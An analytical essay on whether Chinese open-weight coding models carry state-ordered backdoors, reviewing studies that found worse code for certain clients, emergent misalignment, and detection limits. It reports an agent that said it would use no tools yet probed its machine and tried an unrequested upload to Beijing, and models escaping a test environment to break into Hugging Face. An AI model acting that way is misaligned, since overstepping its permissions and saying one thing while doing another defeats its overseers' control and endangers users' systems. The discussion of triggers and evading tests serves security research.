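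The wider pattern is harder to attribute to chance. CrowdStrike reports that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong. Judging by its list of phrases, it seems to have combined each of these with a dozen kinds of client, which would give about 3,000 programs for each topic. With that many programs, even a rise of three percentage points in the rate of insecure code would be unlikely to occur by chance.

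R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. In some cases, R1's visible reasoning included a statement that Falun Gong was sensitive, a decision to help anyway and a detailed plan, but its final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the model itself rather than an external filter. Refusing would not help an agency break into Falun Gong's websites, since R1 can only add vulnerabilities to code it writes.

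The flaws were often crude. In a follow-up test, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur group, but anybody could open the page for managing user accounts without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. In 35 percent of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones. An intelligence service could exploit a missing login, but so could anyone else, and the site's owner might quickly notice it.

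CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. In the experiment that gave the effect its name, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. CrowdStrike thinks training meant to satisfy Chinese content rules may have taught R1 to associate these groups with negative traits, and that this association may have affected the code it wrote.

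Another CrowdStrike result supports this explanation. DeepSeek also trained a smaller model, based on Meta's Llama, on R1's answers, and that model often showed the same biases more strongly. Training on another model's answers seldom transfers a narrow backdoor, but it could transfer a general bias against certain groups. However, DeepSeek chose the training questions, so it could have included a trigger among them.

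CrowdStrike did not publish some results that would help explain why R1 writes worse code for some groups. It gives two Western models' rates of vulnerable code when the prompt names no client, but not their rates for Tibet. It also tested prompts mentioning Islamic State, a group that developers everywhere train their models to avoid, but did not publish those results. If R1 and the Western models all wrote worse code for Islamic State, the most likely cause would be a general tendency to give worse help to groups that models are trained to avoid. Chinese censorship would then determine which groups those are for R1.

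### Booz Allen's comparison of five models

In May 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, which works mainly for the American government, tested four Chinese models: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V4-Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), compares them with one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to write programs, add features to existing ones and find ten flaws that the testers had planted. The clients in the prompts ranged from a US federal agency to a local restaurant.

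Booz Allen reported that Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130 percent when the prompt named a US government agency. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20 and 5 percent, Kimi's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Booz Allen's summary, that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, counts the 5 percent rise the same as the 130 percent one. The company gives no margin of error for any of these figures.

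The margins of error are probably wide. The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* counts 3,389 runs, but Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities. It attributes the gap to refusals. Five models, eight tasks and 27 versions of the instructions make 1,080 combinations, before counting the two languages, so there was less than one scored run per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, so some comparisons have more data, but others must have very little or none.

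Refusals can also distort the scores. If a model refuses most of a federal agency's simple requests but answers the complicated ones, its average score for the agency will be worse even if it writes every program as well as it otherwise would. A fair comparison would include only tasks that the model completed both with and without the agency in the prompt.

The published comparison also changes two things at once, because a prompt that names a US federal agency mentions both a government and a country, while one that names nobody mentions neither. Booz Allen's list of clients includes a Chinese central government agency, which would be a much better comparison, but its published charts do not show that result. Claude's improvement suggests that mentioning a government agency can change a model's code without any Chinese influence. The study included only one American model, so nobody can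 tell whether Claude differs from Qwen because it is American or because it is a different and probably stronger model.

The appendix says that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning that Booz Allen found exploitable mistakes but no hidden entrances in the programs the models wrote. A model itself could still have a backdoor. If somebody had trained Qwen3-Coder to make more mistakes whenever a prompt mentioned a US agency, that mention would be a trigger and the model would have a backdoor, even though its programs contained only ordinary-looking flaws. The main report says that Booz Allen has no proof that the flaws are intentional.

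Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for American agencies, such as a program to detect Chinese hackers, and compared the results with similar requests about Russia. According to its appendix, every Chinese developer's model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". Booz Allen's own chart contradicts this, and SimIS's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), a summary of the study, gives refusal rates of between 8 and 80 percent for the four Chinese models. The appendix also says that each prompt had a Chinese and a Russian version, but it lists nine such pairs and two Chinese prompts with no Russian counterpart, one for whistleblowers and the other for Uyghurs abroad.

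The chart still supports the weaker claim that Chinese models refuse many requests Beijing would dislike, and some of the recorded reasoning is explicit about why. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined to help a Falun Gong organisation partly because China bans the group. Kimi cited Chinese law in its refusals, yet its code was no worse for a US agency. Censorship training therefore does not always damage code for American clients. If it caused Qwen's decline, Alibaba's training must have differed from Kimi's in some way.

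MiniMax's reasoning suggests another possible cause. When the model was prompted for military software, its reasoning cited a rule against "assistance with military or warfare activities" and included arguments for and against refusing. It then produced a program with more errors than usual. A Western developer could easily have the same rule. If such a rule makes a model's code worse when it doesn't refuse, an American defence contractor could get bad code from a model whose developer had never thought about sabotage. This was a single run, so it only suggests a cause to test.

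Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject. It recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and says the United States needs better ways to test foreign models, work for which Booz Allen has "invested in the expertise, tools, and tradecraft". Its measurements may still be right, but they would be easier to trust if it published the individual scores.

### The October study of Qwen3-Coder

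Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models to remove unwanted behaviour, had Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the client (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*). In *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, published by SecurityWeek in October 2026, Arghire reported that the model's programs were 19 percent more likely to be hackable if they were for an American defence contractor instead of a Chinese one.

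Users of the service could sign up, log in and store a private text. Hirundo had the model build 190 versions of the service for each of the two contractors, 190 for a Hong Kong democracy group and 380 for neutral clients. Hirundo then attacked the services with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public test of code security. A service counted as hackable only if at least one attack succeeded, a stricter standard than asking another model to judge the code.

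Naming a Chinese defence contractor is a better control than naming no client, because it is in the same business as the American contractor. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that attacks succeeded against 70 percent of the services for the American contractor and 59 percent of those for the Chinese one. In nearly half of the services for the Hong Kong group, any logged-in user could read everyone's private texts, compared with about a third for neutral clients. Telling the model to write secure code did not help the American contractor. Attacks then succeeded against 74 percent of its services, compared with 59 percent for neutral clients.

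Hirundo calculates that none of these gaps is likely to be due to chance, but they come from different comparisons. One compares the American contractor with a Chinese contractor, another compares it with a neutral client, and the Hong Kong result concerns leaks instead of hacking in general. Four kinds of client and two kinds of failure allow 12 comparisons even without the security instruction, so a few striking gaps are less surprising than if Hirundo had planned only three comparisons.

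The study covers one small model and one task, which Hirundo chose because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a preliminary test. A fresh run could confirm the gap on this task, but a gap chosen this way is a poor guide to how the model behaves on other tasks. By 1 November the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from Alibaba's Qwen team.

Booz Allen's work on Qwen3-Coder is the closest thing to a replication, and it found an effect in the same direction. The effect sizes cannot be compared directly, because Booz Allen reports a 130 percent rise in a score, whereas Hirundo reports the share of hackable services. A share that starts at 59 percent can rise by at most 69 percent before it reaches 100. The studies are also not fully independent. Booz Allen copied the opening of CrowdStrike's standing instructions almost word for word, and Hirundo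 took one of its neutral clients, a football fan club, from Booz Allen. If the models respond oddly to this way of naming a client, that could affect more than one study.

Hirundo then gave Qwen3-Coder further training to remove its tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, which Luria calls "CCP alignment". On Hirundo's own test of 500 political questions, the share of censored or slanted answers fell from 46.6 to 4 percent, and the three security gaps were no longer statistically significant. This supports the censorship explanation, because removing the censorship seems to have removed most of the effect. One comparison still showed significantly worse code for the American contractor than for a neutral client. Hirundo attributes this gap to the type of organisation rather than its country, which would fit the wording explanation.

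Luria goes further and says the experiment proves that "the vulnerability is in the weights". It does, but we learn little about the cause from that. When a company runs a model on its own machines, everything the model does comes from the weights and the prompt, whether the behaviour is an implant, a side effect or a quirk. CrowdStrike had already tested published weights in the same way. Hirundo's success in reducing the gap does not rule out an implant either, because further training could also have weakened a real one. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that it cannot tell from the study whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Hirundo also sells the repair. Luria's description of the earlier studies as "early evidence of backdoors" goes beyond what either CrowdStrike or Booz Allen concluded.

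### What worse code says about an order

A test result supports a state order only if an order would make that result more likely than the other explanations would. A model trained to avoid Tibet would be expected to write worse code for Tibetans anyway, so that result hardly favours an order. Worse code for an American defence contractor is somewhat better evidence, because a contractor is not a taboo subject. But a rule against military work, or a learned association between certain words and poor code, could have the same effect.

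A state would also have little reason to order an effect this small. Of every 1,000 programs R1 wrote for the Tibetan control system, about 270 were vulnerable, and about 190 would have been vulnerable anyway. An agency would get about 80 extra vulnerable programs without knowing which they were. In Hirundo's test, attacks also worked against most of the services the model built for a Chinese defence contractor. State security would be unlikely to choose to leave its own country's contractors that exposed.

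A defender of the compulsion argument can answer that a careful agency would want a small, unreliable effect because it is easy to deny. That is possible, and one extra flaw in a valuable network might be worth a great deal. But an agency would want flaws that its own hackers could find more easily than other people could. Any hacker can use a missing login page, and none of the three companies reports a recurring flaw that would be easier for a particular agency to find.

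Ordinary security flaws are common in AI-written code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four leading American models on 200 tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability. The models solved 83 to 95 percent of the tasks, but only 24 to 36 percent of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw. The security company Checkmarx paid for the study but said it had no influence on the design or conclusions. These rates cannot be compared with CrowdStrike's 19 percent, because the tasks were chosen to be difficult, but they do show that a company that replaced Qwen with an American model would still have to check its code.

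On current evidence, censorship training is the best explanation for R1's poor work for Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong. It accounts for the choice of groups, the refusals and the crude flaws. Two studies found that Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for American clients, so the effect is probably real for that model, but its cause is less clear. Nobody has yet determined whether it comes from political training or from the wording of the prompts.

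### An attempted upload to Beijing

The incident that looked most like an implant was an attempted upload, not insecure code. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, about a test of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model's reasoning included a statement that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection.

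Many people imagine a backdoor in a Chinese model as an unprompted connection to a Chinese server. Cohere said Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing, but Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. It saw such behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a normal rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) points out that a business whose agents take ten million steps a week could still see up to 100 such calls.

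The address itself is weak evidence of a plan. Journalists at VentureBeat found that the storage space the model had tried to reach did not exist, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). It might have existed at the time of the test, however. The model's reasoning had also referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. Alibaba may have trained the model to use tools on practice machines connected to its own cloud, in which case the model could have been repeating an old exercise. Researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought a leftover from training was the more likely explanation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026).

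The security company Check Point then tested whether the upload had a fixed destination. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), it gave the model the recorded upload command with the address missing and let it finish the command 64 times. Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. An implant meant to collect data would need to send it somewhere its owner could retrieve it. In Cohere's own replays, an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination the model made up, but Amazon and Microsoft hosts also appeared.

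Check Point's replays started after the model had begun to use a tool, as Wes points out, and Cohere's also gave the model a command already under way. These replays show where the model might send a file once it is uploading one, but not why it started. Nobody has published the same test on DeepSeek, Llama or another American company's open model, so it is unclear whether the behavior is specific to Qwen or common to AI agents. Cohere also competes with Alibaba, sells its models to governments and used the same post to call for government rules on where models come from.

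A company can decide how to run the model without knowing whether unsafe behavior was intended. An agent that can upload files anywhere is dangerous whether it acts on an order or by mistake, and blocking unapproved connections stops it in either case. The compulsion argument, however, depends on intent, and the published evidence does not settle whether the behavior was deliberate.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

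Booz Allen prompted the models it tested in both Mandarin and English but published findings only from the English prompts. Any Mandarin results may be among the most useful data for distinguishing a side effect of censorship from a deliberate implant. Models refuse political questions more often in Chinese, so a side effect of censorship would probably be stronger in Chinese too. An implant aimed at American companies would need to work in English, and its designers would have little reason to make it stronger in a language those companies seldom use.

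A new study could vary the country and the type of client separately. Researchers would request the same programs for a defence contractor, a hospital and a bank in each of the United States, China, France and India, and phrase each request in a dozen ways. If every defence contractor got worse code, the wording or a reluctance to do military work would be the likely cause. If only American clients got worse code, however the request was phrased, politics or sabotage would be a more plausible cause. The researchers should also run the same prompts on American and European open-weight models of similar ability.

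New studies would need more programs than the existing ones used. They would need about 290 for each client, compared with Hirundo's 190, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 59 and 70 percent at the usual standard of significance. Researchers should also choose their comparisons in advance and have someone who does not know which client each program was written for attack the programs.

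The most direct test would reproduce both possible causes, an accidental side effect of censorship training and a deliberately implanted flaw. Researchers could invent an organisation and take two copies of an American open-weight model. They would train one copy to condemn the organisation in political answers, without showing it any code, and train the other to write flawed programs for it. If the first copy also began to write worse code, that would confirm that censorship training can have this side effect. Researchers could also compare the two copies' refusals, types of flaw and sensitivity to phrasing, then check which copy Qwen3-Coder resembles.

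Hirundo's repair also needs a control. Researchers could give one copy of Qwen3-Coder training that removes its political censorship and another copy the same amount of training on an unrelated subject. If the security gap shrank only in the copy without censorship, the case for a side effect would be much stronger. If it shrank equally in both, any further training might shrink it, and Hirundo's result would be weak evidence about the cause.

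None of these experiments could reveal who gave an instruction to plant a backdoor. Even if a backdoor were proven, a rogue employee or an outsider who had poisoned the training data might have planted it. Proving that a state ordered it would take documents, a witness or intercepted messages, as it did with Crypto AG.

### No publicly documented backdoor

In August 2026 Viola Zhou wrote for the news site Rest of World that nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, even though American officials cite backdoors as a reason for restricting such models. Drecksler (2026) summarises her report in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*. The text that Pliny the Liberator got into DeepSeek-R1's training data is a partial exception, but nobody has linked it to the Chinese state. The Hirundo study and the Cohere incident both came after Zhou's report,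 and neither established a backdoor. Wes wrote on 12 November that Cohere's evidence showed "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor".

This record is some evidence against backdoors, because the testers had good reason to announce any they found. A discovery would bring enormous publicity to a security company or a competitor of Alibaba. The tests also exclude the simplest kind of implant in the models examined. In Hirundo's study, 30 percent of the services written for "a US defense contractor" withstood every attack, so that phrase does not reliably make Qwen3-Coder introduce one of the vulnerabilities BaxBench tests for, at least on that task.

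A better-designed implant could easily have escaped these tests. The backdoor the officer in Hangzhou wants would respond to a particular manufacturer, and a prompt about defence contractors in general might not set it off. It would also produce a flaw that an experienced programmer would miss, and Hirundo's ready-made attacks and CrowdStrike's automated judge might miss it too. None of the three studies searched for unknown triggers, and existing tools for doing so are unreliable on models this large.

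Willison points out in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that without a model's training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that it would add backdoors to the code it writes, even if its weights are public. The same is true of most American models.

Each result also applies only to the version tested. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has since replaced it, and Alibaba has moved from Qwen3-Coder's generation to Qwen 3.8. CrowdStrike tested the raw R1 weights, not DeepSeek's app, so its findings do not cover what the company's own servers might do. A customer can keep testing a model file downloaded last year, but each new release they install needs new tests.

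## How much the argument proves

Even if a Chinese developer would certainly obey an order to plant a backdoor, the state may never give the order. It must first want a backdoor in that particular model and ask the developer for it. The developer must then comply, and the backdoor must work and stay hidden. The chance of an effective backdoor is the product of the chances of these steps, each estimated assuming the earlier ones have happened.

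Nobody outside the Chinese state knows the true values, so the ones in the table are only illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative chance | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The state wants an implant in this model | 0.10 | Who uses the model, and what exposure would cost China |
| It asks the developer | 0.20 | Whether the leadership approves, and whether hacking or recruiting someone is easier |
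| The developer complies | 0.90 | Legal duties, leverage and the courts |
| The implant works and stays hidden | 0.50 | The engineers' skill and silence, users' changes to the model, and detection tools |

The product is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.009, or 0.9 percent. This figure covers only implants made with the company's help, so it excludes the risk that an agency recruits a single engineer.

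### What the law changes

A legal duty to help mainly affects whether the developer complies. Most of the state's leverage would survive repeal of the National Intelligence Law, so repeal might lower the chance of compliance only to 0.80, which would make the chance of an effective implant 0.8 percent. For a company that could fight the order in an independent court, the chance of compliance might be 0.30 and the chance of an effective implant 0.3 percent. On these numbers, the lack of such a court adds five times as much risk as the statute does.

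The law could also affect the other steps. An officer who can cite a statute may ask more readily, and the duty of secrecy in Article 7 may keep engineers quiet. If repeal also cut the chance of a request to 0.18 and the chance of success to 0.45, the overall chance would be about 0.65 percent. That is a noticeable reduction, but changing one's mind about what the state wants would make a much larger difference.

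| Chance that the state wants an implant in this model | Result if compliance is 0.30 | Result if compliance is 0.80 | Result if compliance is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| 0.10 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.50 | 1.5% | 4% | 4.5% |

Someone might choose 0.01 because a discovered implant would endanger what Beijing hopes to gain from open models. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Beijing sees them as a hedge against American restrictions on computing power and a way to build up China's own chip industry. Someone who expects a war over Taiwan, and thinks state security is preparing for it, might choose 0.50. Their estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of 50 even if they read Article 7 the same way.

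### What a clean test changes

Suppose a security team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model contains an implant, and the model passes a test that misses nine implants in ten. If the team tested 100,000 such models, 1,000 would contain an implant, and 900 of those would pass along with the 99,000 clean ones. A pass therefore lowers the team's estimate only slightly, from 1 percent to 900 in 99,900, or about 0.9 percent.

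Bringing the chance down to 0.1 percent would take about 22 independent tests of this quality, or one test that caught nine implants in ten. Real tests are seldom independent, because testers who make similar guesses about triggers tend to miss the same implants.

An alarm from the weak test would also need careful checking. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would flag 990 clean models and 100 with an implant, so about 10 out of 11 alarms would be false.

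A test that finds no backdoor should still slightly lower the estimated probability that one exists. Someone who instead treats the result as a sign that the backdoor is well hidden has made the suspicion impossible to test.

### What each conclusion needs besides the law

An implant is possible if each of the four steps is possible. The published experiments with planted backdoors, together with the state's leverage over developers, are enough to show that, so the conclusion would hold even without the National Intelligence Law.

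It is much harder to show that an implant in a given model is likely. If the probability of compliance is 0.90 and the probability of success is 0.50, the probability of an implant cannot exceed 45 percent, even if the state is certain to want one and to ask for it. Anyone who thinks a particular model probably contains an implant therefore needs strong evidence about the state's plans, which a statute about cooperation does not provide.

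Officials often worry about Chinese models as a group, and a claim about the group is easier to support than a claim about a single model. If 100 models each had a 0.9 percent chance of containing an effective implant, and the chances were independent, the chance that at least one model had one would be 60 percent. But the chances are probably not independent, because the state's attitude to implants affects every developer. If there is a 10 percent chance that the state wants an implant in any Chinese model at all, the chance that at least one model has an effective implant cannot exceed 10 percent.

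A customer has to estimate the probabilities of the same four steps for the United States before concluding that a Chinese model is riskier than an American one. If the only difference is the probability that the developer complies, 0.90 in China and 0.30 in the United States, the Chinese model has three times the risk. If American agencies were also three times as likely as Chinese ones to want an implant, the risks would be equal. Customers may also care whose implant it is. An Iranian ministry, for example, would probably fear an American implant more than a Chinese one.

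Precaution can be justified at any of these probabilities, depending on the possible damage and the cost of the safeguard. The law does not help in estimating the damage or the cost.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The National Intelligence Law covers every Chinese organisation and citizen. Critics can therefore object that if the law were enough to make an AI model suspect, it would make every Chinese product suspect too.

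*How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, accepts this consequence and recommends treating all Chinese citizens and companies as "potential intelligence collectors". One of its examples is a Chinese-owned hotel beside a Swiss airbase. Switzerland closed the hotel in 2023. But a duty that applies to everyone cannot help a security service decide whom to investigate. The hotel attracted suspicion because of its location, and the same law applies to Chinese-owned hotels nowhere near an airbase. The piece also grants that repealing the law would mean little, because the Chinese Communist Party holds itself above the law.

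The argument also extends beyond China and beyond law. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, has applied it to the Chinese computer maker Lenovo and the Russian company Kaspersky, citing their countries' legal structures and history of cyber espionage. CSIS's *China’s Weaponization of Global Cyber Supply Chains* includes Supermicro, an American company, because of China's control over manufacturing. The appeals court in Washington accepted similar reasoning about Anthropic, whose own government distrusted it. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply-chain risk. In its most general form, the argument is that anyone with power over a product might misuse that power, which is true of every supplier.

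A defender can reply that many products may carry a small risk. That conclusion would be absurd only if it meant treating each of them as though it contained a backdoor. The argument's other steps also differ greatly between products, even when the law is the same. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and updates itself constantly, so an intelligence agency would find it useful and easy to exploit. This access was part of the US Commerce Department's case for barring Kaspersky, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. An electric kettle made under the same laws would be of little use to a spy. A downloaded model falls between the two, because it may write important code but has no built-in connection to its developer.

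The objection therefore applies to inferring a backdoor directly from the law, but not to using the law to estimate compliance and then considering the other steps separately for each product.

Some critics conclude from the objection that every model should face the same rules. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all capable models, whatever their origin, and calls singling out Chinese ones a "smokescreen for protectionism". This suspicion has some basis, since the Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that people sometimes exaggerate legitimate fears about supply chains for political and commercial reasons.

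But the proposed tests are for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. A model could pass all of them and still have a backdoor. Adding today's backdoor tests would not equalize the risk either. If a Chinese model had a 1 percent chance of containing a backdoor and an American one a 0.3 percent chance, passing a test that misses nine backdoors in ten would lower those chances only to about 0.9 and 0.27 percent. A customer with good reason to think the risks differed before the test would still have good reason afterwards. Equal testing is a fair way to handle dangers that tests can measure, but tests cannot yet measure the risk of a backdoor.

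### Capability and intent

Another common objection is that a state's ability to do something is not evidence that it intends to. SecurityWeek's *Huawei and Supply Chain Security* described the Huawei dispute as one in which nobody had proved that the company was malicious, but the potential for abuse remained.

Simeon Gilding worked on the problem at the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence agency. In The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020), he divides the risk into "capability, opportunity and intent". He counts the power to compel a vendor as a capability and the vendor's attractive products as an opportunity. He relies on China's record in cyberspace as evidence of intent.

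Gilding's team wrote pages of security measures that might let Australia use Chinese 5G equipment safely, and concluded that none would stop a capable state working through its own vendor. The team also asked what it could do with powers like those in China's 2017 law. It decided it could do a great deal undetected, and plausibly deny everything if caught. An article in Lawfare similarly suggests asking what the NSA would do with the same access to Chinese networks.

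These exercises are a good way to find out what an agency could achieve, but they assume that it wants to try. China's hacking record is strong evidence that Chinese agencies want foreign secrets, but weak evidence that they would alter a language model to get them.

A government and industry working group that evaluated threats from suppliers drew a related distinction between that task and the fuller one of assessing risk, according to an appendix published by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency. The R Street Institute (2019) argued that the US government should usually weigh the threat and the vulnerability case by case instead of blacklisting whole countries, though it accepted that some risks are great enough to justify a ban.

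Security planners reasonably reply that intentions can change after a country has come to depend on a product. Malcolm Turnbull was Australia's prime minister when it barred Huawei and ZTE from its 5G networks in 2018. Bermingham reports in *Australia’s Huawei 5G ban is a ‘hedge’ against future Chinese aggression* that Turnbull later called the decision a "hedge against adverse contingencies", because friendly countries may not stay friendly. This reasoning suits telephone networks well because the vendor keeps maintaining the equipment, so a network can be, in Gilding's words, "one update away from being owned".

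A downloaded model is different because the file does not change. If it had no backdoor at release, a later dispute between governments cannot add one. The planner's reply does apply to new releases and to hosted models, which the developer can change at any time. Suppose the chance that the state wants a backdoor is 0.02 in ordinary times and 0.50 in a serious crisis, and the chance of a crisis before the next release is 0.10. The average for that release is then 0.068, more than three times the ordinary figure. A customer who stopped installing new versions when the crisis began could avoid most of the increase, unless the state had acted before anyone else saw the crisis coming.

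However, stopping may be difficult. Sharma compares the dependence that free models create to Huawei's strategy in telecoms. A company that has built its software on Qwen may not be able to go long without new versions.

A government would also find it hard to remove a model that turned out to contain an implant. A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out. The joint report of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee compares this with replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment, for which Congress funded a $5 billion programme. Models can be harder to find than radios on masts, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. Replacing a model can also take months.

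The difficulty of removing a backdoor is a good reason to keep records of which models are in use, even before there is any evidence of one. It is a weaker reason to avoid a particular model, because it does not make that model more likely to have a backdoor.

### What else the buyer could use

The four steps estimate the risk of using a Chinese model, but a buyer has to compare that risk with the risks of the alternatives, none of which is risk-free.

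In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face wanted AI help to analyse the attack, but the leading American models it tried treated the attackers' commands as a request for help with hacking and refused. It then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that the model helped the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) took the incident as a warning against judging a model's security value by the country it comes from.

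In this case the Chinese model was a reasonable choice. The alternative was a slower investigation during an emergency, and Z.ai had no obvious reason to hide traces left by OpenAI's models. A company investigating a suspected Chinese attack would have more reason to use a different model, or at least to check the results with a second one.

An American company can also run a Chinese model on an American cloud service. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argues that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She is right about access orders, but moving the model to another server does not remove a backdoor, and the cloud company may not have looked for one. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that models Microsoft does not sell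 directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

A customer that uses a closed American model avoids the risk that China will compel the developer, but it must send its data to the provider and cannot keep a fixed copy of the model to test. An American open-weight model would avoid both problems, but the House committees found that the United States has none that is competitive at the price and performance the market demands.

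Price comparisons can also mislead. Gilding objected to a Huawei-commissioned estimate that excluding the company would cost Australia up to A$12 billion in economic output by 2035. He thought the comparison should include the cost of extra security measures and the risk of higher prices once competitors had gone. Both could apply to a free model, especially if the customer has to review its code more carefully or later needs a commercial licence.

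### A hobbyist and a defence contractor

A hobbyist and an American defence contractor could both accept the 0.9 percent estimate and still reasonably make different choices about using the same downloaded Chinese coding model.

The hobbyist is writing a video game. A backdoor meant for arms manufacturers would probably never activate. If the worst outcome cost $1,000 in lost work and repairs, the expected loss (damage multiplied by probability) would be $9. A year's subscription to an American model costs $240, so this risk is not a good reason for the hobbyist to switch.

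The contractor writes software for missiles, and an effective implant could cost it $100 million. Its expected loss is $900,000. If an American model would cost $300,000 more, the contractor should switch. It should switch even if the American model had a 0.3 percent chance of containing an equally harmful implant, because switching would still reduce the expected loss by $600,000.

The contractor's decision would change if it thought the state was much less likely to want an implant. If it put that probability at 0.01 instead of 0.10, its expected loss from the Chinese model would be $90,000, less than the extra cost of the American one. The hobbyist would keep the Chinese model even if that probability were 0.50.

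American rules already treat some users differently from others. The first exclusion order under the 2018 supply-chain law was published in September 2025 and concerned Acronis, a Swiss software company. It covered only contracts involving the intelligence agencies and systems that hold especially sensitive intelligence, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, such orders can bind federal contractors and subcontractors but not other private companies.

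In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the department cited data protection and the risk of malware. The order did not cover private computers or personal use, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*.

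A defence contractor that uses a Chinese model also takes on political risk. The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a Pentagon procurement memo, tells contracting officers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for nearly all purposes. A contractor that builds on Alibaba's Qwen could therefore put its government business at risk even if the model is safe.

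Fedasiuk also wants a higher standard for federal contractors than for ordinary users. He would forbid contractors to use models that process data on servers in, or accessible to, countries designated as foreign adversaries. This ban would protect contractors against access orders but not against an implant in a downloaded model.

The two kinds of user are also hard to keep apart. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* warns that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. If the hobbyist publishes part of the game as free software and the contractor's programmers use it, the contractor gets whatever flaws the model put there. The contractor cannot prevent this by choosing its own model carefully, so it also has to check the code it takes from other people.
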